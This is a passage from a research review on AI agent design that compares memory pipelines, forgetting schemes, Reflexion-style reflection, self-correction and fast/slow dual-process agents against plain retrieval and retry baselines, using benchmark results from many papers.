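| Consolidation | Removes near-duplicates at intervals; a stronger setting merges similar records into summaries | Yes |
| Forgetting | Deletes low-value records, especially those that resemble many others | Partly; the tests varied its strength |
| Knowledge graph | Links records through the people and things they mention | Only together with hybrid retrieval |
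| Hybrid retrieval | Searches the records and the graph | Only together with the graph |
| Maturation | Keeps a new summary out of searches for about a week | No; every record counted as mature |
| Reconsolidation | Lets new information alter a record for an hour after its retrieval | No; the data had almost no contradictions to resolve |

The main test was LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories. In its larger version, each question comes with 475 chat sessions. Plain retrieval, which searched the original turns and gave GPT-4o the ten closest matches, answered 71.2 percent of the questions correctly. The human-inspired pipeline scored 70.1 percent with a budget of 200,000 tokens. The confidence intervals for the two scores overlap almost completely.

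Kerestecioglu and colleagues call this a context budget, but in practice it limits the size of the store, because GPT-4o can read only 128,000 tokens at once. The comparison wasn't fully matched, since the pipeline could retrieve 35 records for each question and plain retrieval only ten. The pipeline did much worse with smaller stores, scoring 65.6 percent at 115,000 tokens and 38.8 percent at 25,000.

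The ablation used the smaller version of LongMemEval, with about 50 sessions per question. Plain retrieval scored 78.4 percent. Removing near-duplicates lowered this to 76.8 percent and adding the graph lowered it to 74.8 percent, but both drops were within the range of chance. Merging similar turns into summaries cut the score to 48.4 percent. Yet merging comes closest to the theory behind consolidation, in which the brain slowly extracts general knowledge from particular episodes. Kerestecioglu and colleagues conclude that consolidation should remove duplicates, which many programmers would regard as ordinary database maintenance, and should not summarize.

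Recall of the user's preferences looked more promising, rising from 56.7 to 70 percent after the software removed duplicates. But there were only 30 such questions, so the gain is four more correct answers and isn't statistically significant. In the larger version, the pipeline and plain retrieval both scored 53.3 percent on preferences.

The clearest gain was in storage. On a record of 120,000 events from a code editor's issue tracker, the pipeline shrank the store by 58 percent. Its retention precision, a measure of whether it kept events that later activity referred to, was 97.2 percent, compared with 75.4 percent for keeping everything. The dataset has no questions for an agent to answer, so the result doesn't show that an agent would work better with the smaller store.

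When the researchers tested which signals separate substantive chat turns from filler, recency did barely better than chance and received a weight of 0.019 out of 1. Generative Agents gives recency a third of the total weight, but uses it for a different task, choosing among records for a particular situation. Adding the current date to the prompt and a date to each retrieved record raised scores by about 10 points on every benchmark. This supports Pink and colleagues' view that episodic memories should keep their context, although a timestamp was enough to produce the gain.

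### Does forgetting help?

Forgetting might improve an agent's answers as well as save space. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) found that old and new experiences compete for the limited space in a prompt, so a useless record can displace a useful one. Deleting useless records would reduce that competition.

FadeMem, a system by Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, gives each record a strength that fades along a curve modelled on human forgetting:

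strength after t days = initial strength × exp(−λtᵝ)

The rate λ is lower for more important records. The exponent β is 0.8 in a long-term layer, where forgetting slows over time, and 1.2 in a short-term layer, where it speeds up. A record with an importance of zero loses half its strength in about 11 days in the long-term layer and 5 days in the short-term layer. Each use strengthens a record, and the system deletes records that become too weak. A language model also merges related records and resolves contradictions between them.

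Wei and colleagues tested FadeMem on LoCoMo, another benchmark of long conversations. FadeMem's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100, was 29.43 on questions that require combining several facts. Mem0, a widely used memory system, scored 28.37, and a standard retrieval system from the LangChain toolkit scored 25.75. FadeMem also stored 45 percent less.

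FadeMem's ablation removed the two-layer structure, the merging and the conflict resolution one at a time, and the score fell to 19.45, 13.63 and 22.88 respectively. No version switched off only the fading, so the ablation can't show whether forgetting helps. All three reduced versions scored below LangChain's retrieval, which has none of these parts. This may be because each part makes up for damage done by the others. For example, FadeMem holds at most 1,500 records, and without merging it may have to discard more of them.

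In *Selective Forgetting*, Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026) tested their own memory system with and without forgetting. They stored the histories behind all 500 LongMemEval questions in one graph of 27,021 nodes, which represent things such as people, events and preferences. Their forgetting module scored nodes by recency, frequency of use, number of links and age, then deleted the lowest-scoring 9.8 percent. Word overlap with the correct answers stayed the same, while the share of answers that a language model judged correct fell from 30.0 to 28.4 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Forgetting saved some space with little or no harm to the answers, but it didn't improve them. A useful control would delete the same number of nodes at random, since losing a tenth of such a large graph might do little harm regardless of which nodes were deleted.

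Developers may also have reasons other than accuracy to delete records. In *FSFM*, Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) mention storage costs, outdated preferences and the legal right of people in the European Union to have personal data erased. That right requires deleting particular records on request, which a gradual forgetting curve can't guarantee.

### Comparisons with a plain search

Many papers on agent memory compare a new system mainly with other memory systems. Two large studies from October 2026 instead compared such systems with plain retrieval from the original history.

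Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems in *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, including MemoryBank, which is known for a forgetting formula that the researchers switched off. The table shows their results on the smaller version of LongMemEval, with each system in its original configuration and the same open-weight model, Qwen3-30B, answering the questions.

| Method | Model calls to build the memory | Minutes to build | Accuracy |
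|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 0 | 0 | 78.0% |
| LightMem | 109 | 6 | 64.0% |
| HyperMem | 364 | 88 | 61.8% |
| Mem0 | 418 | 42 | 57.0% |
| MemoryBank | 48 | 8 | 56.2% |
| A-Mem | 988 | 215 | 47.4% |
| SimpleMem | 34 | 24 | 46.4% |
| Whole history in the prompt | 0 | 0 | 22.2% |

Plain retrieval also came first on a second benchmark, BEAM-100K, though by a smaller margin. The result depends on search quality. With an older embedding model, plain retrieval scored only 63.2 percent on LongMemEval, slightly below LightMem. A researcher who used that baseline could have concluded that LightMem's processing was worthwhile. *MemDelta* (2026) likewise found, across three model families, that conclusions about agent memory shifted once it varied the parts of the set-up one at a time.

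Zhou and colleagues tested each unchanged store with eight search methods and eight limits on the amount of retrieved text, to separate the effect of what a system stores from the effect of how it searches. Plain retrieval was still strongest overall. In one setting with 1,000 tokens of retrieved text, it led by 9.7 points on LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed, which many memory systems have special components to handle.

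The best of six memory systems beat the best of three plain ones at recognising when the history didn't contain an answer, by 6.7 points on LongMemEval and 15 on BEAM-100K. These categories had only 30 and 40 questions, and the larger number of memory systems gave them more chances of a lucky score. Memory systems also led on LongMemEval when the answering model was very small or could read only 200 tokens of retrieved text. Condensed records make sense there, because they fit more facts into the same space.

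Zhou and colleagues then skipped the search and gave the model exactly the records that came from the relevant parts of the conversation. With four of the six systems, the model still did much worse than with the original text, so those four had lost information while building the memory. MemoryBank and A-Mem had kept nearly everything, but their best scores dropped by 21 to 22 points when the records had to be found by search. Plain retrieval had a similar gap, which suggests that finding the right record is a bigger problem for these systems than storing it in a clever form.

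The other study, *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026), tested 11 memory systems with three newer models on three benchmarks. Only nine of the 99 resulting scores beat plain retrieval with two rounds of searching, while 22 beat plain retrieval with one round, which is a fairer comparison for some of the systems. The paper traces the losses to records that left out details, split one fact across several entries, mixed it with unrelated material or reworded it so that it no longer resembled the question.

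Better models have strengthened the case for putting the whole history in the prompt. This approach scored 22.2 percent in the study by Zhou and colleagues. When He and colleagues tested it with GPT-5.6 Luna on a sample of the same benchmark, it scored 84 percent, compared with 82 percent for one round of plain retrieval and 90 percent for two. On MINT-Eval, a harder benchmark where similar pieces of information interfere with one another, GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest when given the whole history.

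Some results favour structured memory. HippoRAG 2, which organises text in a graph and is inspired by a theory of the hippocampus, averaged 53.2 percent over six benchmarks in a table published in *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (2026). Keyword search averaged 48.8 percent and embedding search 41.7 percent, all with GPT-4o mini. However, HippoRAG 2 did worse than two rounds of plain retrieval in every test by He and colleagues. *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* proposes letting the agent search the raw chat logs, and finds that this rivals structured memory.

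Poor results for a memory system can also come from the way researchers set it up. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) reports scores for two systems that it describes as implausibly low for published work. Accuracy also depends on how many records a system retrieves. On LongMemEval, Mem0's accuracy rose from 26.7 to 45 percent as the number of retrieved records increased from 5 to 40, while the accuracy of an embedding search of the raw text rose from 35 to 51.7 percent.

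### Having a past and handling it

The simplest way to test whether past information helps an agent is to switch it on and off without changing the model. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) did this with an agent that acts in an environment. Retrieving past experience into the prompt nearly tripled the agent's success rate, to about 49 percent, though this comparison was exploratory, not a preregistered primary test. Training experience into the weights instead left agents near the baseline, which is discouraging for the proposal by Pink and colleagues to consolidate episodes that way.

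Two papers from a 2026 ICLR workshop try to separate the effect of having stored information from the effect of how the agent handles it. In one, *Which Memory Operation Drives Recovery?*, an agent worked through a stream of coding problems followed by mathematics problems. A controller could adjust how the agent retrieved records, how it wrote them and how it managed the store, and the experiment compared adjusting all three, one at a time or none. The agent solved 39 percent of the coding problems without memory and between 54 and 61 percent with it. Memory therefore added at least 15 percentage points, while the ways of running it differed by at most 7. Adjusting how the agent managed the store helped most. The controller learned its settings by statistical trial and error, so this result supports maintaining the store well but doesn't show that imitating human memory helps. After the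 switch to mathematics, the results soon converged because the model could already solve most of those problems.

*Memory Transplants for LLM Agents* also moved agents from coding to mathematics, but varied separately whether they kept their memory mechanism and their stored records. Moving the mechanism helped some of the five systems and hurt others, with no general pattern. When agents could read the old coding records but not add new ones, they did little better than with no memory. Past information seems to help mainly when it contains something the new task needs. The weaker of the two models gained up to 15 points from a transplant and the stronger up to 7.

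Processing raw records can help when they are long and the agent needs a lesson from them. He et al. gave agents records of earlier tasks and found that, on web tasks, condensing these into workflows or strategies could beat retrieving the full records. On tasks that involved calling software tools, several of the same methods did worse than plain retrieval. The dreaming experiment described earlier also fits this pattern, since its agent had a very small memory and an accurate rewrite greatly improved recall.

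An agent can also keep both the processed memory and the original history. When He and colleagues added a search of the original history to three memory systems, all three improved. On LongMemEval, SimpleMem rose from 73.6 to 82.8 percent, just above the 81.4 percent of two-round plain retrieval, while the other two stayed below plain retrieval. On PersonaMem-v2, where the agent has to infer preferences the user never states outright, all three combined systems beat plain retrieval by 0.3 to 4.3 points. Part of that gain may come from searching two stores and reranking the results, but it is some of the better evidence that processed memory can add something the raw history doesn't.

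## Does reflection help, and which part of it does the work?

Agents that reflect on a failed attempt and try again usually beat agents that get only one attempt. Much of that gain comes from the extra attempt and from finding out that the first one failed. The lesson the agent writes about its failure improves results in some recent experiments and worsens them in others. Without external feedback on whether an attempt succeeded, asking a model to review its own work helps mainly on problems whose answers are easy to check.

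### How Reflexion works

The best-known design comes from *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). One of its examples, from the household game ALFWorld, goes through these steps:

1. Attempt. The agent has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picks up the mug, walks to a desk that has no lamp, and tries twice to switch one on.
2. Outcome signal. An evaluator marks the attempt as a failure.
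3. Written lesson. A language model reads the record of the attempt and writes that the lamp was on desk 1, so the agent should go there first.
4. Stored lesson. The scaffold saves this text, keeping at most the last three lessons.
5. New attempt. The scaffold resets the game and adds the lesson to the prompt. The agent goes to desk 1, takes the mug and turns on the lamp.

Reflection in Generative Agents differs in that it needs no report of success or failure.

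The source of the outcome signal varied by benchmark. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the scaffold compared each answer with the answer key, so the agent learned between attempts whether it had been right. In ALFWorld, the game reported when a task was complete, and either a simple rule or a language model decided when to abandon a failing attempt. On programming problems, the agent wrote as many as six tests and ran its code against them.

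Reflexion solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over repeated attempts, beating an agent that retried without lessons by 22 percentage points. It gained 20 points on HotpotQA. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, it scored 91 percent, compared with 80.1 percent for a single attempt by GPT-4. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, it scored 3 points below GPT-4. The agent's own tests were less reliable on MBPP, where 16.3 percent of the programs that passed them were wrong, compared with 1.4 percent on HumanEval.

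Shinn and colleagues ran a small factorial ablation on 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into the language Rust:

| | Without self-written tests | With self-written tests |
|---|---|---|
| Without written lessons | 60% | 60% |
| With written lessons | 52% | 68% |

The lessons lowered the score by 8 points without tests and raised it by 8 points with them, an interaction of 16 points. Without tests, the agent couldn't tell when to stop, so it kept editing programs that already worked. Each 8-point change is only four problems, though.

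In a second ablation on HotpotQA, the prompt included the full record of the last attempt. Adding a written lesson raised accuracy by a further 8 points, so the lesson helped beyond what the record alone provided. Lessons did not help in two other tests. A small open model scored 26 percent on HumanEval with or without Reflexion, and in WebShop, a simulated online shop, the researchers stopped after four attempts because the agent showed no sign of improving.

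### Self-verification and stored skills in Voyager

The agent in *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) plays Minecraft by writing programs. The scaffold runs each program in the game and returns any error messages. A separate GPT-4 call then uses the agent's current state, including its inventory, to judge whether the program completed the task and, if not, to suggest a fix. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task. Successful programs go into a skill library, and the scaffold retrieves the five most relevant ones for each new task.

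Removing self-verification from Voyager reduced the number of different items the agent discovered by 73 percent, the largest drop among the three types of feedback. The name "self-verification" is somewhat misleading, because the critic that performs it reads the real game state, which is external feedback. The critic's verdict also determines when the agent moves on and which programs enter the library, so the ablation removed several functions at once. None of Voyager's ablations replaced the critic with a plain check of the agent's inventory, which would have shown how much the written criticism contributed.

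The skill library mattered most for later tasks. The agent made its first wooden and stone tools about as soon without it, but took 29 rounds on average to make iron tools, compared with 21 for the full agent. In a new world, with four unfamiliar tasks and three attempts at each, the full agent always succeeded and needed 18 to 21 rounds on average. Without the library, it needed 26 to 36 rounds and failed once. Giving the library to another agent, AutoGPT, raised its successes from none to four out of 12. These figures are rough because each condition had only three runs, but they suggest that keeping tested code helps.

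Both projects are now history. They used models from early 2023, and later experiments have separated the parts of reflection more carefully.

### Separating the ingredients

A Reflexion-style agent differs from a plain one in at least four ways, and each needs its own control. The examples below come from the agent that had to move a project meeting.

| Ingredient | In the meeting example | A control that isolates it |
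|---|---|---|
| Another attempt | The agent tries a second slot | The same number of attempts, with nothing carried over |
| External feedback | The booking system reports that no room is free | The same attempts without the report |
| Written lesson | "Check the room's calendar first" | The raw record of the failure, or a lesson about a different task |
| Stored lesson | The agent reads the lesson again next month | Deleting the lesson between tasks |

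*SRPO* (2026), which trains models with reflections, includes controls for the written lesson. One gives the model a real reflection on a different problem, which keeps the length and style but removes the relevance. Another replaces the reflection with a single line stating whether the previous attempt was correct.

External feedback can help in two ways. It may show what went wrong, as an error message does, or it may only signal when to stop. Even a stop signal alone helps, because it keeps the agent from changing correct answers.

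### Self-correction without an answer key

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removed that protection. Models answered a question, reviewed their answer, and answered again. In one version, the scaffold checked each answer against the key and stopped as soon as an answer was correct. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The tests included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

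| Model and test | One answer | Up to two revisions, with the answer key | Two revisions, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Reflection raised accuracy in every case when the answer key was available and lowered it in every case when it was not. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer on GSM8K, it was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse.

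A signal to stop can by itself account for most of the gain on CommonSenseQA. Each question has five options. If GPT-3.5 had picked at random from the options it hadn't yet tried each time it was told it was wrong, two more guesses would have fixed half of its errors and raised its score to about 88 percent. It scored 89.7 percent after reviewing its answers, so the reviews can explain little of the gain.

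Huang and colleagues found two other sources of apparent gains. The first was generating several answers. In a method called debate, several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K, debate scored 83.0 percent using nine responses, while taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2 percent. The second source was a poor first prompt. An earlier paper had reported that self-correction raised the score from 44 to 67 percent on a task that required text containing a list of given concepts. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the first prompt, one call scored 81.8 percent, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1 percent.

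### Trying again without a lesson

If an agent can check its answers, the obvious alternative to reflection is to try again. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues tested this in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) on 164 HumanEval problems, averaging results over five runs. Their "retry" baseline called GPT-4 up to five times, stopping once its code passed the example tests in the problem description. Their "warming" baseline did the same but increased the randomness of later attempts.

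| Method, all with GPT-4 | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |

Reflexion cost more than either form of retrying and scored lower. The comparison isn't exact, because Reflexion ran for at most two iterations and wrote its own tests. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether reflection would help on harder programming tasks.

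*Are Retrials All You Need?* (Potamitis and Arora, 2025) gave each method a fixed budget in dollars instead. The researchers tested GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B on HumanEval, HotpotQA and the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. Each method kept retrying its unsolved problems until the money ran out. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning, with no reflection between attempts, beat Reflexion on all three benchmarks with both models, and reached 94 percent on the Game of 24. But Potamitis and Arora expected Reflexion to overtake the simpler methods on HumanEval with a larger budget. Retrying also requires a way to recognise a correct answer, which is easy in the Game of 24 but requires the hidden answer key on HotpotQA.

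*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) is the best test so far of whether the written lesson helps. It gives every method the same first attempt and up to six attempts in total. An agent that simply retries also finds out when it has succeeded, so the methods differ only in what the agent carries over from its failures.

| Setting | Retry without memory | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% |
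| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0% | 51.0% |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0% | 55.0% |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0% | 46.0% |

Reflexion did better in four settings and worse in two. On WebShop, where the original Reflexion agent had made no progress, it improved GPT-5.4 nano's score by 16 points (95 percent interval 8 to 25), a gain too large to attribute to chance. Two other methods that carry written advice forward also helped in some settings and hurt in others. The experiment gave each method the same number of attempts but not the same number of tokens, so the methods that use written advice could use more computation.

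A further experiment with GPT-4o mini separated writing a lesson from using it. The agent wrote a lesson after each failure, but the scaffold sometimes hid the lessons from the next attempt. On ALFWorld, the success rate was 76.1 percent when the agent always saw its lessons and 74.6 percent with no lessons. It was highest, at 81.3 percent, when the lessons were hidden a quarter of the time. The agent solved 15 tasks only when it always saw its lessons, and 13 others only when it retried without them. Bai and colleagues explain this as a trade-off, because a failed attempt can have several explanations and a lesson based on the wrong one keeps the agent from trying something else.

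The HotpotQA results also cast doubt on Shinn and colleagues' original finding that their plain agents never solved a question on a later attempt if they failed the first. Without lessons, the agent Bai and colleagues tested later solved 14 of the 64 questions it had first failed. It finished at 50 percent, one point above the version that always used lessons.

### Critics and feedback in newer agents

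Developers often add reflection by instructing the agent to criticise its work before submitting it. Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, tested such an instruction with Claude Opus 4.6 on 110 fluid-dynamics simulations. The agent solved 106 with the instruction and 106 without it. However, only four cases left room for improvement, and the instruction applied before the agent ran the solver, when it had no failure to reflect on.

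Feedback from running the software seemed to matter far more. The agent solved 71.8 percent of cases with up to two calls to the simulation tools and 96.4 percent with up to ten. Shi and Zhang attribute the rise to repair, but some of it probably comes from complicated cases. A typical case needs two calls even if nothing goes wrong, and complicated ones need more, so they can't be solved under the lower limit.

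Feedback from a person can also supply information that a model can't find by itself. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models revised responses that researchers had deliberately corrupted. The larger model fixed the problem in 95.6 percent of cases with a user's complaint and 86.3 percent without one. For the smaller model, the figures were 77.9 and 42.7 percent. However, *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models often fail to fully incorporate even good external feedback. The paper rules out overconfidence, familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as causes, but doesn't identify the actual cause.

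When a critic steps in may also matter. *Evaluating System Design Choices in Biomedical AI Agents* compares six arrangements of a critic and a tool retriever in Biomni, an agent for biomedical research, each with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 60 percent, with the retriever and a critic that stepped in only at the end of a run. The benchmark has just 50 questions, so that score has a standard error of about 7 points, and picking the best of 12 combinations tends to overstate how good the winner is. More criticism can also hurt performance. In *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents*, Meneses dos Santos and Oliveira (2026) found that doubling the limit on critic calls lowered an agent's score in a science game from 64.33 to 52.95.

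### Reflection inside reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have trained many models to reason at length before answering. These models often reach an answer, write something like "wait, let me check", and keep reasoning. If such checks corrected many mistakes, a separate reflection step might be redundant.

Kang, Deng and colleagues measured how often reflection changes whether an answer is correct in *First Try Matters* (2025). They collected 3,427 reasoning texts from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every point where a candidate answer appeared, and the researchers counted everything after the first candidate as reflection. More than 90 percent of the reflections left the answer's correctness unchanged, either confirming a right answer or repeating the same wrong one. Usually fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right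 one. Reflection took up 16.8 to 47.8 percent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Training on reflections helped mainly by improving the models' first answers. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on reasoning texts cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total number of tokens the same in each dataset. Models trained on texts with six candidates scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on texts with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. The researchers suggest that the longer texts helped because they show several ways to solve the same problem.

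Late checks also achieved little in other studies of these models. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), checking after an answer led DeepSeek-R1 to correct five failures, all formatting errors. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

These counts exclude any mistake that a model corrects before first stating an answer, and correction seems to work better at that stage. *FoE* (2026) reports that reflections become rarer, less complete and shallower after a model's first solution. The researchers also inserted hints that something had gone wrong early in the reasoning. During the first solution, models truly corrected the error 67.1 percent of the time and only appeared to correct it 32.4 percent of the time. In later solutions, false corrections and refusals to correct outnumbered true ones. Because the hint is external feedback, this result shows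 that a model can repair an error once it is pointed out, but not that the model would have noticed the error unaided.

### When reflection helps

Models can correct themselves without outside help when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) makes this case with SAT problems, which ask for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values can be very hard to find but are simple to check. After one revision with no external feedback, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6 to 93.6 percent, and the other four models also improved. Revision made a correct answer wrong in at most 2.1 percent of SAT cases, compared with up to 13.25 percent on harder reasoning and knowledge questions.

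This answers the broadest reading of the paper by Huang and colleagues, which tested older models on questions that are harder to check. It doesn't fully answer their point about compute, because Stav and colleagues compared two or three model calls with one and didn't test whether sampling several answers and checking each would have done as well. Stronger models also had less to gain. On open-ended reasoning questions, a Gemini Pro model's score rose only from 80.9 to 82.3 percent. Models can also revise by default. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99 percent of turns, and its score fell.

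A reflection must also identify the right mistake. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) develops a theory in which reflection helps if it can find the earliest wrong step, since later steps build on that error. In a simple test of whether a model can do this, a small model often found the exact step where researchers had planted a mistake in a chain of arithmetic, though it sometimes pointed to a later one.

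*REFLEX* (2026) uses a well-matched control to show that relevant evidence matters. Its agent writes programs to control a simulated two-part pendulum, and a critic comments on an image of how the last program behaved. The agent reached its target after an average of 5.5 model calls when the critic saw the correct image, 9.5 when the image was blank, and 14.7 when it came from a different program. Without a critic, the agent needed about 10.3 calls, so a critic with a blank image helped little, and one with the wrong image slowed the agent down. All the agents eventually reached the target in each of ten runs.

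Lessons may be more reliable when they draw on several attempts. *Hippo* (2026), tested with GPT-5.6 Sol, writes a reflection on each attempt, then turns the reflections into more general lessons for later tasks. The full system solved 72.9 percent of tasks on the web benchmark WebArena and 88.5 percent on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The scores fell to 68.7 and 85.6 percent when it skipped the written reflections and built lessons directly from the raw records and a judge's feedback, and to 66.5 and 83.8 percent when it kept the reflections but skipped the general lessons. Both versions also dropped some processing, which may account for part of the loss. In another WebArena test, the system solved 70.1 percent of tasks with lessons from comparing several attempts and 61.3 percent with separate summaries of each attempt. These are some of the best results for written reflection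 with a recent model, and they concern lessons that carry over to new tasks, where retrying can't help.

When an agent retries a single task, it also needs a way to consider that its lesson may be wrong. Bai and colleagues built a scheduler that lists several possible explanations of a failure and divides the remaining attempts among them. In one case from WebShop, the agent had selected the right shade of foundation, but the purchase still failed. The scheduler kept the shade and assigned three of the five remaining attempts to looking for a different product and two to rechecking the first one. The next attempt succeeded. Of the methods that use lessons, only the scheduler beat plain retrying in all six settings, by 1.6 to 17 points, although the two gains with GLM-4.7-FlashX could be due to chance.

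## Does dividing an agent into fast and slow systems help?

An agent can save a lot of computation by giving routine steps to a small, fast model and calling a large, slow one only when needed. In 2023 this design produced high scores on simulated science tasks, but the experiments didn't separate the effect of the division from that of the fast model's special training. In a later ablation, most of a further improvement seems to have come from an ordinary check that rejects invalid actions. Single models can now vary how much they reason, so the best remaining reasons to divide an agent are cost and speed.

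### Dual-process theory

Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people immediately think it costs 10. Dual-process theory explains such mistakes with two kinds of thinking, often called System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. In the version that Evans and Stanovich (2013) defend in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, fast processes supply a default answer, which a person gives unless slower reasoning intervenes.

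Psychologists disagree about whether there are two systems. Critics object that the theory comes in many versions with vague definitions, and that a single process could explain the same data. They also doubt that the features of each system go together. An experienced driver, for instance, changes gear on purpose but with hardly any effort. Evans and Stanovich accept that some criticisms hold against some versions, but argue that critics wrongly treat a family of theories as one. In *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (2018), Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues similarly reply that a later critique attacks a view contemporary theorists have rejected.

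An agent divided into fast and slow systems could work well whether or not human thinking is divided that way. Meneses dos Santos and Oliveira use the fast/slow distinction as an engineering abstraction and don't claim that their agent thinks as people do.

### How SwiftSage works

The best-known agent of this kind is *SwiftSage* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2023). It plays ScienceWorld, a text game with 30 types of school science task, such as boiling a substance or testing whether it conducts electricity. The game awards up to 100 points, with partial credit for intermediate steps.

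The fast part, Swift, is a language model with 770 million parameters. Lin and colleagues trained it on about 62,000 actions from an "oracle", a program written for the game that finds short, correct solutions. Swift reads the last ten actions and their results, along with the agent's surroundings and inventory, and proposes one action at a time. The scaffold switches to the slow part, Sage, under any of four conditions:

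- The agent has gone five steps without gaining points.
- Swift proposes an action that the game doesn't currently allow.
- Swift proposes a critical decision, such as giving the result of an experiment.
- The game's reply shows that something unexpected has happened, such as a stove failing to work.

Sage prompts a large model, such as GPT-4, twice. In the first call, the model identifies which objects the task requires, which are still missing, what the subgoals are, which one comes next, and whether the agent has made a mistake. In the second, it turns the next subgoal into a list of about five actions. The scaffold carries these out without calling a model again, then returns control to Swift.

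Ordinary code controls when the agent switches between the fast and slow systems, and it relies heavily on external feedback. SwiftSage, for example, can detect that its score has stopped rising, whereas a person solving the bat-and-ball problem gets no signal that the first answer is wrong.

### The 2023 results

With GPT-4, SwiftSage averaged 84.68 points over 270 test episodes, compared with 36.43 for ReAct and 45.34 for Reflexion, which had up to four attempts. SwiftSage used 757 tokens per action, while ReAct used 1,971 and Reflexion 2,983. But Swift alone scored 49.22, more than either ReAct or Reflexion with GPT-4. Swift's training on the oracle's solutions therefore explains a good part of the lead, since the other agents were given only one or two worked examples of each type of task.

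| Task length | Swift alone | Swift with GPT-3.5 | Swift with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 78.68 | 72.81 | 92.22 |
| Medium | 32.90 | 55.34 | 77.79 |
| Long | 35.55 | 57.99 | 83.00 |
| All | 49.22 | 62.22 | 84.68 |

Adding a slow model helped on medium and long tasks, but using GPT-3.5 as the slow model made the agent worse on short ones. On the task of finding a plant, its score fell from 94.4 to 58.3. Handing a step to the slow model helps only if it handles that step better than the fast model would.

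Lin and colleagues didn't test Sage alone, so their results can't show whether the agent needed Swift. They also didn't compare the four switching rules with a simpler rule, such as calling Sage every ten steps.

*KC-Agent* (2026), which describes an agent that improves machine learning models, tests the fast and slow halves separately and together. Average accuracy was 0.754 for the fast half, 0.762 for the slow half and 0.768 for the combination. Token use differed more, at 643 for the fast half, 37,781 for the slow half and 847 for the combination. The fast half uses few tokens because it reuses solutions that the slow half found earlier, so the saving would probably shrink on tasks unlike the earlier ones.

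Plain agents have since caught up on ScienceWorld. On Microsoft's leaderboard for TALES, a collection of text games, OpenAI's o3 scored 93.0 percent on that benchmark at medium reasoning effort. In *TALES*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave each model a short general prompt and at most 100 steps, without training it on oracle solutions. The test episodes and rules differ from SwiftSage's, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a high score no longer requires two models.

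### Adding memory and self-reflection

Meneses dos Santos and Oliveira built a SwiftSage-style agent and ran a factorial ablation of two additional modules. Swift was again a small trained model, but Sage ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model.

The memory module writes a short record after an informative event, such as a gain in score or a rejected action. It retrieves up to three records when Swift fails to produce a valid action and up to five when Sage makes a plan. The self-reflection module checks actions before they reach the game and calls a critic, also running on Qwen2.5-7B, if the agent seems to be repeating itself without making progress. Each version played up to 271 episodes.

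| Version | Mean score | Tasks completed | Slow-model calls per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 51.67 | 23.99% | 24.6 |
| With memory | 53.83 | 26.94% | 19.1 |
| With self-reflection | 64.33 | 41.33% | 15.7 |
| With both | 64.62 | 43.17% | 14.1 |

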